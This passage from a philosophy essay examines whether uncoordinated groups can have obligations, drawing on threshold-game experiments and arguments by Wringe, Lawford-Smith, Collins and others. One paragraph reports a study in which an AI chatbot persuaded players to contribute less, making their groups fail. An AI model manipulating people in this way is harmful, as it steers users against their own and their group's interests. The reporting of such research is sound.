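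We can measure the group's ability by assuming that everyone tries. Suppose the car is crowded, and anyone who gets up has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the attacker in time, again independently. If all five try, the chance that at least two reach him is about 99.95 per cent. If he were so strong that it took all five to hold him, the chance of success would be 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. So the five are more able to stop the weaker attacker than the stronger one. This is a natural way to understand degrees of ability, and it fits Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's test of degree. If each bystander has only a 50 per cent chance of trying, the chances of success fall to 74 per cent and 2 per cent, but the group's ability is unchanged.

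These figures also show why spare members help a group. If two of the five are enough, three can stay in their seats without spoiling the attempt, but if all five are needed, a single reluctant person makes it fail. Spare members can also make people less afraid of ending up alone. Suppose a passenger gains 10 if she gets up and someone joins her, loses 4 if nobody does, and gets 0 if she stays in her seat. Like Ines and Ruth, she needs a chance of more than 2/7 that someone will join her, but now any of four people can do so, and each needs only about an 8 per cent chance of acting. The example ignores any temptation to leave it to the others.

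The assumption that people act independently is probably the least realistic one, because strangers in an emergency watch each other. In the extreme case, they all copy whoever moves first, so all five get up or nobody does, and each outcome has a 50 per cent chance. Compared with independent decisions, this lowers the chance that enough of them act from 81 per cent to 50 per cent if the victim needs two bystanders, but raises it from 3 per cent to 50 per cent if he needs all five.

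## Estimating success from experiments on threshold problems

The probabilities in the subway example are only illustrative, since nobody knows how likely each passenger was to get up. But economists have measured how often strangers succeed at a similar problem in the laboratory. Each player receives some money and decides how much of it to pay into a common account. The players keep what they have left if the account reaches a target, and will probably lose it otherwise. Safety from this loss is a threshold good, meaning the players secure it once enough of them, though not necessarily all, have contributed.

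Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran the best-known version in 2008. Six players started with €40 each and could pay in €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. They could not talk, but they could see what the others paid. The target was €120, the total a group would reach if everyone paid €2 in every round. The researchers varied the probability that players who missed the target would lose the money they had kept. At 90 per cent, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50 per cent only one of ten did, and at 10 per cent none did.

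All thirty groups had the same €240, so the differences reflect what success was worth to them, not what they could contribute. If her group reaches the target, a player who has paid her fair share keeps €20. If nobody pays anything, she can expect to keep €4 on average when the risk is 90 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent and €36 when it is 10 per cent. The groups that faced a 10 per cent risk could have reached the target, but doing so would have left their members worse off on average. It is harder to explain why half the groups failed at 90 per cent, since success would have left everyone much better off. Probably some players expected the others to pay too little, and a player who is sure that her group will miss the target does best to stop paying.

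### Unequal players and pledges

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game*, kept these sums and set the risk at 50 per cent. They had 40 groups of six students, and a computer made everyone's choices for the first three of the ten rounds. In half of the groups, it paid €2 a round for each player. In the others, it paid €4 a round for three "poor" players and nothing for three "rich" ones. Either way, the account held €36 after round three. In half of the groups of each kind, players could then make a non-binding announcement of how much they planned to pay, and could make another after round seven.

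Without pledges, five of the ten equal groups reached the target, but only two of the ten unequal groups did. With pledges, seven equal groups and six unequal groups succeeded.

Every group had enough money. Each needed another €84, and each player could pay in up to €28 over the seven remaining rounds. Even the poor players had €28 left, so any group could have added €168, twice what it needed. In the unequal groups, the three rich players alone could have covered the whole €84, though they would have kept only €12 each.

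Inequality seems to have made it harder to agree on who should pay what. In the unequal groups that succeeded, the rich paid more in the later rounds, until rich and poor had each paid about €20 over the whole game. In the groups that failed, the rich paid €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the poor players but only 62 per cent of the rich agreed that the rich should have paid more. Pledges could help, because a rich player could signal early that she would pay extra. They also gave players a reason to trust each other. The experiment doesn't show which effect mattered more, and with only ten groups in each condition, the success rates are uncertain. If pledges made no difference, a rise from two successes to six or more would still happen by chance about one time in twelve.

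Talking probably doesn't persuade everyone. In a 2020 experiment with a similar game, messages about mood and prospects helped cooperative players keep contributing when their group had fallen behind, but had no effect on committed free riders (*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*).

### Known and unknown thresholds

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found in 2012 that groups cope well with not knowing how bad a catastrophe will be, but badly with not knowing how much they must do to prevent it. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2014) tested how precisely people need to know the threshold. In the experiment, 500 students in groups of ten played a single round for real money. Each student had €31 and could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Each chip bought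 paid every player €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15. Players announced how many chips they planned to buy before buying them.

In one condition the threshold was 150 chips. In the others, players knew only that it lay in a range around 150, with every value equally likely.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
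|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 condition each had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. In the three widest ranges, every group but one was certain to suffer the loss.

Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a sharp break between the second and third rows. Suppose a group is about to buy just enough chips to be safe wherever the threshold lies, and one player considers buying one €1 chip fewer. She saves €1 and gives up her own €0.05 return, so she gains €0.95. If the range is *r* chips wide, the missing chip adds 1/*r* to the probability that she loses €15. So it pays her to buy the chip only if:

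15/*r* ≥ 0.95, which means *r* ≤ 15.8

When the range is 10 chips wide, skipping the chip costs her €1.50 on average, so she should buy it. When the range is 20 chips wide, skipping it costs her only €0.75 on average, so she is better off leaving the purchase to the others, but so is each of them.

With a little arithmetic, the groups in the bottom rows could have found a pattern that was certain to work and good for everyone. Ten players with 20 chips each could buy 200, which was enough in every condition. If they had all done this, each would have gone home with €30, compared with €16 if nobody had bought anything. So not knowing their parts doesn't explain why they failed. Each player could gain by doing slightly less than her part, and had good reason to suspect that the others would too. The threshold experiments are therefore mainly a test of trust and incentives, even though the researchers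 varied only what people knew.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, found a similar but weaker effect over ten rounds. In each of 40 groups, six players started with $40 each and could make pledges before rounds one and six. Players who missed the threshold lost 90 per cent of what they had left. Nine out of ten groups succeeded when they knew that the threshold was $120. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, only three out of ten paid in $120. Other groups started with this wide range but were given a narrower one halfway through. Four out of ten reached $120 after learning that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and seven out of ten after learning that it was between $108 and $132. The rise from three to seven could be chance, but the groups with the most precise warning paid significantly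 more in the second half.

The three out of ten shouldn't count as a plain failure, though. To be certain of safety when the threshold might be $240, the players would have had to pay in everything they owned. If a group pays in *Q* dollars, its members can expect to keep this much between them:

(240 − *Q*)(0.1 + 0.9*Q*/240)

This is highest when *Q* is about $107. The groups paid in $101 on average, so as a whole they came close to the best available result. The groups with the most precise warning have less of an excuse, because they could have been certain of safety for $132, or $22 each, and only two out of ten paid that much.

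### From success rates to abilities

Barrett and Dannenberg's groups of ten students had enough money to succeed even when they failed to reach a threshold between 140 and 160 chips. When similar students had the same money and choices but were told that the threshold was exactly 150, most groups reached it. Reaching 160 takes only one more chip from each player, which everyone could afford. On Collins's definition, the groups that failed were therefore able to succeed. Someone who thinks that ability also requires knowing one's part could disagree about a group that had no way of working out what to do, but these groups had a way to work it out.

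Success rates are better evidence of ability than of inability. In these games, a group's chance of succeeding if it tries must be at least as high as the overall success rate, which also counts the groups that didn't try. A 90 per cent success rate therefore shows that such groups are very able to do the task in those conditions, but a 10 per cent rate may only show that, like the lazy father, they seldom try.

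*Cooperative climate action under background risk* (Luo, de Boer and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of about 90 per cent among players who couldn't talk. Fifty-two groups of six, mostly students, played ten rounds with the same choices and target as Milinski's players. Each player had 40 tokens, worth €10, and missing the target cost them 90 per cent of what was left. Without any added risk, 15 of 17 groups succeeded. In two other conditions, players also faced a 20 per cent risk of losing everything whether or not they reached the target. Economic theory predicted that this would make cautious people pay in less, but 15 of 17 groups succeeded in one of these conditions and 17 of 18 in the other, where a bonus made up for the extra risk. One reason for these high rates may be that the researchers used the payments to buy real carbon permits, so players could do some good by paying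 in.

A single success is much weaker evidence. Even if each group had only a 10 per cent chance of reaching the target, at least one of ten groups would reach it 65 per cent of the time. The one successful group in Milinski's 50 per cent condition might just have been lucky.

A success rate from one game may not carry over to a slightly different one. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, also set the risk of loss at 50 per cent, but used groups of four who played online for ten rounds. Each player had 40 coins, and the target was 80. Of the 44 groups whose members made their own choices, 37 (84 per cent) succeeded. Only one in ten groups succeeded in Milinski's experiment, and five in ten of Tavoni's equal groups without pledges did. We can't tell how much of the difference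 comes from the smaller groups rather than other changes.

Terrucha and colleagues then surprised the players with a second game in the same groups. Groups that could pay any whole number of coins from zero to four in each round succeeded 91 per cent of the time in both games. But across all 44 groups, those that had failed the first game were less likely to succeed in the second. Their members had as much money as before and more experience of the game, so they had probably lost confidence in each other.

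In another 71 groups, each player programmed a software agent in advance and couldn't step in once the game had started. These players paid in at least as much on average, but only 42 of their groups (59 per cent) succeeded, because some groups overshot the target while others fell short. People who make their own choices can adjust as they go, like the rowers, and pay a little more if they see in round eight that the account is behind target.

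### Where the laboratory differs from the world

These groups had between four and ten members, who could easily keep track of one another. The stakes were low, and Luo's players earned an average of €4.33 from the game. It isn't clear whether higher stakes would help, because people would have more reason to avoid the loss but would also lose more by paying in vain. Players also knew the rules. Hurlstone and colleagues, for example, started a game only after everyone had correctly answered questions about them. Tavoni and colleagues warn that cutting emissions is much more complicated than reaching a known target.

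The groups also didn't need every member to contribute. In Milinski's game, three players who paid the maximum in every round could reach the target without any help, although they would have nothing left. We can learn little from the success rates in these games about joint necessity, where the outcome fails unless every member does a part.

Outsiders can also make success less likely by talking to the members. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,283 people for 307 online games with up to five players and five rounds. Each round, every player received ten tokens, worth up to 50 cents, and the group needed an average contribution of six tokens per player. If it fell short, there was an 80 per cent chance that everyone would earn nothing that round. In some games an AI chatbot urged each player to pay in more, which raised success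 rates, but only for the first few rounds. In others it urged them to pay in less, which had a larger and longer-lasting effect. The chatbot took no tokens, so these groups had the same means as the rest. This is close to the case that worried Wringe, in which someone talks a group out of a plan that would have worked.

No outsider in any of these games could take money back out of the account. Suppose a seventh person could withdraw €20 after the last round of Milinski's game. The six players would then have to pay in €140 to be sure of reaching the target. If he could withdraw any amount, they could never be sure of reaching it, so in coalition logic they would count as unable to do so, however well they had done without him.

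## Deciding whether "ought implies can" allows a group obligation

We can use "ought implies can" to rule out a group obligation, but not to establish one. For example, three strangers in a lift can sing "Happy Birthday" together, but they have no duty to, because nothing important depends on it.

It is harder to say whether an uncoordinated group could have an obligation when the stakes are high. Held's five bystanders could probably have saved a life together, but some philosophers deny that the five had an obligation to do so, because they think a random collection of passengers isn't the kind of thing that can have obligations.

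### Only agents can have obligations

Wringe calls this view the Agency Principle. It may look too obvious to need an argument, but Lawford-Smith bases one on "ought implies can". As Wringe reconstructs it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever ought to do something can do it.
2. Whoever can do something can try to do it, and is reasonably likely to succeed.
3. Only agents can try to do things.
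4. So only agents have obligations.

Some philosophers reject the third step because several people can arguably try to do something together. Aas accepts the conclusion but argues that unorganised groups can be agents. Wringe replies that the second step gives the wrong meaning of "can" for groups.

Lawford-Smith also considers an argument for group obligation that starts from blame. A hundred people drop litter into a small lake on a hundred consecutive days, and on the last day the pollution kills the fish. On this argument, the people together killed the fish and are responsible for doing so, so they must have had an obligation not to do it. Lawford-Smith agrees that responsibility and obligation go together, but she argues that there was no single entity that could have had an obligation to spare the fish, so no group is responsible for killing them. Each person is responsible only for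 her own litter, even if the blame for a hundred pieces of litter adds up to less than the blame for destroying a lake's fish.

This sounds right about her lake, but that may be largely because she stipulates that each litterer had good reason to think nobody else was littering. Suppose instead that a sign on the shore shows how many pieces the lake contains and warns that the hundredth will kill the fish. Nearly all of the litterers could still say that their own piece made no difference, but the claim that nobody was responsible for more than a piece of litter would be much less convincing.

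Lawford-Smith also objects that group obligations guide no one, and calls them "impotent". If we tell humanity to stop climate change, no human being learns what to do next. Some crowds, like the prisoners in her labour camp example, do act well without a leader, but she says that people who respond to one another this way don't need to be told that their group has an obligation. So talk of group obligations is superfluous at best, and at worst it hides the fact that nobody has worked out who should do what.

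Wringe had already argued in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010) that such obligations can be addressed to someone, because they require something of the individuals who make up the group. This is often true. When a lifeguard shouts "everybody out of the pool" to a crowd, every swimmer knows what to do. Wringe's answer is less helpful when each person's part depends on a plan that nobody has made. Lawford-Smith's charge is therefore fair against some, but not all, claims about what "we" ought to do.

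### Restating the principle for several people

The usual wording of "ought implies can" mentions only one agent. Wringe thinks this wording is fine for individuals, but that for groups the principle should say that if several people together ought to do something, then they together can do it. When we say that some people can lift a rock, we attribute to them the same ability we would attribute to one very strong person who could lift it alone, but it doesn't follow that they form an agent. In May 2017, shortly before a British general election, it might have been true that Theresa May and Jeremy Corbyn, who led opposing parties, could make the result close. Nobody would conclude from this that they formed a single agent.

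Even some critics of group obligations find it natural to apply "ought implies can" to several people together. Albertzart observes that nobody can require her to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, because she can't, and that joint inability seems to rule out joint duties in the same way. She disagrees with Wringe about what a joint ability is, and so about which groups have one.

Schwenkenbecher holds a similar view. In her opinion, "have an obligation" can be true of several people together, as "dance together" can. In Schwenkenbecher (2023), in *Commentary for NASSP Award Symposium*, she repeats the conditions from her book under which people have a collective obligation:

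- they face a morally important problem that they can deal with together but not individually;
- careful moral thinking leads all of them, or enough of them, to believe that something they could do together would be best;
- all of them, or enough of them, are in a position to work out what to do.

The condition about dealing with the problem together contains a capacity principle, which requires that the people who share the obligation be jointly able to meet it. No group agent needs to have this ability.

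Schwenkenbecher is more cautious than Wringe about large groups. The second condition ties obligations to what people would believe after taking due care, and members of a scattered crowd often have little evidence about one another. She distinguishes between strongly collective and weakly collective obligations. The strong kind usually arises in small groups whose members can talk to each other, and may require members to take up the slack if others fail. Members of large, dispersed groups usually have only the weak kind. Collins quotes her as saying that ordinary citizens' obligations to address poverty are often collective only in the sense that the group's best course of action determines what each individual should do. This is quite close to Lawford-Smith's position, although the two use different terms.

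Both restatements assume that a plurality can have an obligation, so they would beg the question if Wringe or Schwenkenbecher offered them as proof of group obligations. But the same complaint applies equally to Lawford-Smith's reading, which assumes that the one who "can" must be a single agent. Wringe says he is trying only to rebut one objection, not to prove that humanity has obligations. For that purpose, he only needs to show that the plural reading makes at least as much sense of the excuses we accept as the single-agent reading does.

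Wringe's main evidence is the sinking boat, where the swimmers can't excuse themselves by saying that they were unable to save the others. This shows that their excuse is bad, but not that they had an obligation as a group. Each swimmer could see that jumping out would help and would be only a small burden to her, so perhaps each had an individual duty to jump. Wringe himself calls the collective obligation explanation attractive but not compulsory.

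Wringe's defense of his use of excuses is weaker. Somebody might object that we only excuse agents, so any argument from excuses already assumes agency. Wringe replies that, according to Pettit, it can make sense to blame a group that isn't yet an agent in order to make it one, and that anything we can blame we can presumably also excuse. But parents scold a toddler for snatching toys partly so that he will become somebody who knows better, and this doesn't show that he already has a duty not to snatch.

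A better test would be a case where each person does what she individually ought to do, yet together they still seem to have failed to do what they ought.

### The two doctors

Estlund's doctors, Slice and Patch, provide such a case. Each knows that the other is going to play golf instead of operating, and what happens to the patient depends on both of them:

| | Patch stitches | Patch plays golf |
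|---|---|---|
| **Slice cuts** | The patient lives | The patient dies in agony |
| **Slice plays golf** | The patient dies in agony | The patient dies painlessly |

Mellor and Shea, in *What Are We to Do?*, point out that Slice ought not to cut. Patch won't be there to stitch, so cutting would lead to an agonising death rather than a painless one. Patch ought not to stitch, for the same reason. Yet the sentence "Slice and Patch ought to slice and patch" sounds true. It would be false if it meant only that Slice ought to slice and that Patch ought to patch.

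They conclude that the sentence has another meaning, which they call a "joint ought". In this sense, it is about what the two doctors should do together, given everything they could do together. They can jointly reach any of the four outcomes in the table, and the best is the one where the patient lives. The subject of this "ought" is the two people, not a group agent made out of them.

Conversely, individual "oughts" can hold without the corresponding joint "ought". Amy and Brad's grandmother has dementia and gets upset if more than one relative visits on the same day. Next Saturday is a rare visiting day, but each knows that the other has booked a day at a spa. So Amy ought to visit, because Brad won't, and Brad ought to visit, because Amy won't. But it is false that they jointly ought to visit, since their grandmother would be worse off if both came than if neither did.

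Mellor and Shea test whether "Slice and Patch ought to slice and patch" means only that it would be better if they did. They change the story so that Slice has injured her hand and can't operate. It would still be better if the two doctors saved the patient, but Mellor and Shea think we are no longer tempted to say that they ought to. This suggests that the original sentence was about what the doctors were to do, not just what would be good. It also fits Wringe's proposal, because the joint "ought" disappears when the joint ability does.

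This is the best argument so far that an "ought" can belong to several people and not to each of them. But it relies on how the sentences sound to the two philosophers, and other people may hear them differently. On this view, Slice is also in an odd position, because she and Patch ought to operate but she ought not to cut. If she asks what to do this afternoon, only the second "ought" seems to help her. Lawford-Smith could say that the joint "ought" is idle. But the hospital manager could sensibly tell both doctors "You ought to be operating" if he rang the golf club and got them both on the line.

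### Can a crowd make a decision?

Collins takes a middle position. She thinks that humanity is probably able to alleviate global warming, but that it has no obligation to. Unlike an ability, an obligation is supposed to guide somebody's action, and she thinks it can do this only if whoever has it can make decisions. Her argument is that:

1. Uncoordinated groups can't make decisions.
2. Only something that can make decisions can have an obligation.
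3. So uncoordinated groups can't have obligations.

She intends this mainly for groups such as "humanity" or "carbon emitters", and leaves open whether people in much smaller groups might share obligations.

To support the second premise, Collins notes that we address orders, requests and demands to adults, companies and states, but not to volcanoes or babies. When we advise someone or demand something of them, we leave the decision to them. One could object that a baby has obligations but is always excused from them. Collins answers that people who are excused normally still have something such as regret or a duty to apologise. A guest who misses a wedding because her train broke down should apologise, but nobody expects an apology from a baby who cries through the ceremony.

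For the first premise, she examines three ways in which an uncoordinated group might seem to make a decision.

The simplest way a group might decide is by aggregating its members' decisions. Suppose that every human being decides to halt climate change, perhaps because each is inspired by the others. Collins denies that humanity has decided anything. Each person had the final say over only her own decision, and we explain more by saying that everybody decided than by saying that humanity did. A majority would not be enough either, unless the group had a rule that majorities decide, and a group with such a rule would already be on the way to being an agent.

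The members might instead reach the same decision through debate. Collins imagines an internet forum where people argue about climate change until they all decide to aim at halting it. Some influence others a great deal, but each still has authority over her own decision. Someone who says "I'll do whatever others in this forum do" is following the decisions of many individuals, not a decision of the forum.

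The third candidate is a conditional commitment. In an example from David Velleman, I say that I'll go for a walk if you will, and you reply, "Then I will." Velleman argues that the two statements together settle what we both do, though neither does so alone. Collins replies that this would count far too many things as group decisions. A driver might decide to turn left if the car in front does. Her turn then depends on both drivers' decisions, but they haven't decided anything together. Velleman can exclude this case, because he requires each statement to be public and one to be a response to the other. Collins then argues that such an exchange may cause our behaviour without being a decision, since not every cause of behaviour is one.

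Collins is convincing about aggregation and debate, but less so about the walk. If someone asked the two walkers who had decided to go, they would probably say "we did", and it isn't clear why they would be wrong. This objection matters little when the group is humanity, because billions of people can't exchange commitments as two walkers can. The first premise is therefore most plausible for the very large groups that Collins has in mind.

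Collins's critics have mostly questioned the link between obligations and decisions. In 2020 Gunnar Björnsson, Olle Blomberg, Schwenkenbecher and Wringe responded to an earlier version of her argument, in which she had not yet discussed these three cases. According to Blomberg and Petersson, Wringe suggested that it may be enough if a group can do what an obligation requires fairly reliably and not by a fluke. Björnsson had argued in 2014 that several people can share an obligation if they are sensitive to the right motives, and that these sensitivities can be the individuals' own. Collins doubts that we would demand anything of a creature that could be motivated by an obligation but couldn't make decisions accordingly. This is a weak objection to Björnsson, because the individuals in his account can make decisions, and Collins notes that his proposal is less ambitious than the one she is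 attacking.

In *Groups and Second-Person Competence*, Knudsen (2025) argues that a group is open to demands, such as "Y'all owe me an apology!" said to one's family, if its members can jointly sympathise with someone, act on that sympathy, and judge their own conduct through feelings such as guilt. A loosely structured group can do all of this without a procedure for making decisions. That may well be true of a family or a carriage full of passengers, but it is harder to imagine humanity jointly feeling guilty.

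One could answer Collins's argument more directly by saying that an obligation can have many bearers. The five bystanders would then share one obligation, and since each of them can make decisions, her premises wouldn't rule it out. Collins replies that in large groups such an obligation still couldn't guide anyone. Suppose that God or aliens ordered us through a giant loudspeaker to halt climate change. Anyone who heard the order would feel that God or the aliens had overestimated her powers.

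She would, but the reason seems to be what the voice asks for more than the number of people. In her own nose-touching example, Collins imagines aliens who order everyone to take part or see the planet destroyed. That order would guide billions of people.

Collins could say that each of us would then just have a duty to touch her own nose, with no need for a group obligation. Together with Lawford-Smith's charge, this creates a dilemma for defenders of group obligations. If members can see their parts, individual duties are enough to describe the case, and if they can't, the group obligation doesn't help them. The case of the two doctors is a possible way out, because both know their parts but neither has a duty to act while the other is on the golf course.

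### Reasoning from the group's standpoint

Blomberg and Petersson try to explain how an obligation that belongs only to the group could guide its members. In their main example, a fire has trapped one child in one room and two children in another. Agnetha and Benny arrive from opposite sides and can't communicate. Rescuing anyone from a room requires both of them to go there, and there is time for only one room. It seems clear that they ought to save the two children.

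It is surprisingly hard to get this answer if each asks only "What ought I to do?" Agnetha should go wherever Benny goes, and Benny should go wherever Agnetha goes. If Agnetha thinks that Benny will go to the two children with probability *p*, she can expect to save 2*p* children by going there and 1 − *p* by going to the single child. So she should go to the two children if:

2*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/3

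If she has no idea what Benny will do and treats both rooms as equally likely, she can expect to save one child by going to the room with two children and half a child by going to the other, which seems to favour the first room. Blomberg and Petersson object that she knows Benny can reason the same way. If he does, he is sure to go to the two children, which contradicts the 50 per cent chance she started from.

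They think that people escape from this circle by asking "What ought we to do?" The answer is obviously to save the two children, and each can then work out her or his part. Economists and philosophers call this team reasoning. On Blomberg and Petersson's account, several people have a collective obligation to do something if and only if:

- it would bring about the morally best outcome available;
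- they are jointly able to do it in the circumstances;
- each of them is able, in the circumstances, to look at the situation from the group's standpoint, to reason about what they ought to do together, and to recognise this as something they could do.

The members needn't reason in this way, as long as they could. Suppose Agnetha and Benny are both so weak-willed that neither would help, and each knows this about the other. It would be pointless for either to run to the two children alone, so neither has an individual obligation to. But Blomberg and Petersson hold that the two still have a collective obligation, and are together to blame if the children die. They say the same if both are racists who refuse to save the children because of the children's skin colour.

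They argue that Schwenkenbecher can't say this, because she ties a collective obligation to each member's duty to think about the problem as a group member, and such thinking would be pointless here. Schwenkenbecher may not accept that description of her view. She writes that people who all stand by without a morally significant reason are not excused, even if each correctly expects the others to do nothing, because each ought to have signalled that she was willing to help.

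On Blomberg and Petersson's account, Slice and Patch presumably have a collective obligation to operate. The obligation can guide them, because each can ask what the two of them ought to do and find the answer in the top left of the table. This is a serious reply to the charge that group obligations can't guide action. The account also helps explain why the manager's telephone call makes sense, since Blomberg and Petersson add that addressing people collectively can prompt them to think as a group.

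It gives less support to obligations for humanity. They say that people picked at random from the world's population don't have a collective obligation merely because each can think as a member of some group. The circumstances must also encourage them to think this way, for example because people share a small space or can easily signal to each other. Experiments they cite suggest that a common fate also encourages it, so a danger to everyone might bring humanity a little closer to meeting their condition. Humanity would still have to be jointly able to avert the danger, and its members would have to be able to recognise what they could do.

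One doubt about this account is that people may not need team reasoning. Agnetha only has to think there is more than a one-in-three chance that Benny will go to the two children, and she can reasonably expect that of a neighbour who knows that two lives are worth more than one. Blomberg and Petersson reply that such guesses about psychology may explain what people do but don't show that it is rational. That may be right for perfectly rational people who know nothing else about each other, but ordinary neighbours know more than that, and it seems rational for them to use what they know.

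A more serious problem is that their account sometimes gives no final answer. In another example, there are five children in the building. Agnetha can certainly save one on her own, and Benny can certainly save another, but the other three are in a room that Agnetha and Benny can only clear together. Suppose morality lets each of them care more about personally saving a child than about how many children are saved overall. From her own standpoint, Agnetha may then go to the child she is certain to save. From the group's standpoint, she ought to do her part in saving the three. Blomberg and Petersson say there is no neutral standpoint from which she could choose between these. They accept this as a surprising consequence of their view, but it doesn't help Agnetha, who has to choose a room.

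### The argument from regret

Wringe has since offered a positive argument for group obligations in *Collective Regret and Collective Obligation without Collective Agents* (2025). He argues that when people could have avoided a harm by acting collectively, those who could have contributed may appropriately feel a kind of collective regret. This applies even if no individual or group agent was in a position to prevent the harm, provided that they could have formed a suitable group agent. He takes this to suggest that groups that aren't agents can have obligations.

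He had made a related point about the German army in his 2020 paper. We might expect the soldiers to feel ashamed or guilty about failing to stop Hitler, and might blame them if they felt nothing. Those feelings would make sense if the soldiers had together failed to meet an obligation, even though no single soldier could have stopped Hitler.

The argument has some force against Collins. She says that regret or the need to apologise can remain when someone is excused from an obligation, but not when a creature never had one. If regret is appropriate for Held's bystanders as a group, then by her test they look more like someone with an excuse than like a baby.

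But people can appropriately regret things they had no obligation to prevent. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel terrible in a way that a spectator won't, and we would think less of him if he didn't. Guilt would be better evidence of an obligation than regret, but whether blameless members of a group should feel guilt is more controversial.

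The regret also has a rival explanation. Wringe requires that the people could have formed a suitable group agent. Lawford-Smith would say that in such cases each person may have had a duty to help form one, for example by signalling that she was willing to cooperate, and that she should regret her own failure to do so. To rule this out, we need people who did all they could and still have something to regret. A good candidate is the passenger in Schmid's version of the subway case, who called the police and appealed to everyone in the car. She might naturally say "we should have saved him" and not "I should have saved him", but Lawford-Smith can answer that the passenger is expressing sorrow about what happened, not admitting that she shared in breaking an obligation.

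### If "ought" does not imply "can"

This analysis depends on "ought implies can" being true. Psychologists and philosophers have tested whether ordinary speakers accept the principle, with mixed results.

In 2015 Buckwalter and Turri published eight experiments in which people read about someone who was unable to do what morality seemed to require. Participants repeatedly said that the person was still obligated to do it, but whether they blamed him depended heavily on whether he was able to act.

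Vladimir Chituc and colleagues followed in 2016 with three experiments. In the first, a man promised to do something and then became unable to do it. Most participants said that he still ought to keep his promise if the inability was his own fault, but not if he was blameless. In the second, judgments about what he ought to do correlated with judgments about blame, not ability. In the third, the same pattern held for moral "oughts" but not for claims about what someone ought to do to get what he wants.

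Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa replied to Buckwalter and Turri in 2017, arguing that the earlier design had misled participants. They reported that people did make obligation depend on ability once they improved the design. The dispute is therefore partly about how to ask the question. It also concerns individuals, so it tells us little about how people would judge groups. But the results are a reason for caution about Mellor and Shea's injured surgeon. If Slice had hurt her hand on purpose to avoid operating, some of Chituc's participants might well have said that she and Patch still ought to save the patient.

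Even if most people rejected "ought implies can", philosophers could reply that most people are mistaken or use "ought" in more than one sense. But if the principle is false, Lawford-Smith's argument that only agents have obligations fails at its first step. Wringe makes this point and adds that the argument would also fail if the principle held for individuals but not for groups.

Giving up "ought implies can" would remove one objection to group obligations, but it wouldn't show that any exist. It also wouldn't answer Collins's argument, which relies on the claim that obligations have to guide decisions, or Lawford-Smith's complaint that it is useless to tell humanity what it ought to do.

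Rejecting "ought implies can" would, however, weaken the common excuse that a group was unable to act. Suppose the people of a fishing village have let their only lifeboat rot, and a ship is now sinking within sight of the harbour. If "ought implies can" is true, they have no obligation to rescue the crew today, although we can blame them for neglecting the boat. If it is false, they may still have that obligation and be failing to meet it. In either case, someone who wants the crew rescued would need to call for help from elsewhere, such as the next village.

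## Working out what each member ought to do

Lawford-Smith also uses her piano case to ask what an obligation on a group means for its members. The child under the piano will die unless the four removal men, Kewa, Tom, Mark and Jonno, lift it off soon. Even if the company ought to lift the piano, it can't be true that Kewa ought to, because lifting it takes all four men. The natural answer is that each man ought to do a share. She thinks the shares should depend on what each can do, so a strong man takes more of the weight than a weak one, just as we expect the rich to give more to charity than the poor. A man's share also includes persuading the others to do theirs.

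But suppose Tom, Mark and Jonno have run away because they can't bear to see a child suffer. Kewa would achieve nothing by trying to lift his corner of the piano, and he would do better to look for help. So what he ought to do depends on what he can expect the others to do.

### Four structures

What each member ought to do depends on the other members in different ways for different tasks. Lawford-Smith distinguishes four structures, which we can illustrate by changing the size of the company and the weight of the piano.

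| Structure | With the piano | What each man ought to do |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental good | Every push eases the child's pain a little | Push, whatever he expects of the others |
| Joint necessity | All four men are needed | Lift, unless he reasonably believes that at least one of the others won't |
| Threshold good | Any four of eight men are enough | Lift, unless he reasonably believes that enough of the others will |
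| Threshold good with harm | Four of eight men are enough, and more would get in the way | Lift, unless he reasonably believes that so many others will that his help would do harm |

She qualifies this for threshold goods. A fifth man may still have to help four who are already lifting if he could make their work easier, even though they could manage without him.

Lawford-Smith's rule for threshold goods seems to need another exception. Suppose the company has eight men and Kewa knows that the other seven have fled. He doesn't believe that enough others will lift the piano, so the rule requires him to do his share of the lifting, even though he can't lift it alone. She rejects futile duties elsewhere in the paper, so she should presumably also excuse someone who reasonably believes that too few others will help. The same applies to cases where extra helpers do harm.

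A threshold good with harm is the hardest to secure without talking. If eight men each tossed a coin to decide whether to lift, at least four would lift 64 per cent of the time, but exactly four would lift only 27 per cent of the time. Schwenkenbecher gives an example of this problem in which three people have a table that only two can lift at once. They can't all have a duty to lift it, and picking two of them would be arbitrary, so she concludes that all three ought to see to it that two lift and the other keeps out of the way. To do this, they will usually have to talk or at least gesture to each other.

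### What "unless" does

On Lawford-Smith's wording, Kewa has to lift unless he reasonably believes that somebody else won't. If the other three bend down, take hold of the piano and wait for him, his stubborn belief that they are about to leave doesn't excuse him, because it ignores the evidence. If she had instead made his duty depend on a reasonable belief that the others will lift, he could escape it just by failing to form that belief, for example by not looking.

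She makes the duty depend on what Kewa reasonably believes, not on what the others will actually do, because she thinks nobody can be obliged to do something they have no way of knowing about. For example, a man has no obligation to rescue a child from his swimming pool if he couldn't have known that a child was near it.

Lawford-Smith's wording is too strict when acting alone is dangerous. Aas points out that none of Caligula's bodyguards can reasonably believe that the others won't join an attempt on the emperor's life. Each guard would therefore have to strike under her rule, whatever the risk to him. Aas's replacement lets a member hold back if he isn't sure enough that the others will act. How sure he needs to be depends on what is at stake, as with the two guards at the dam.

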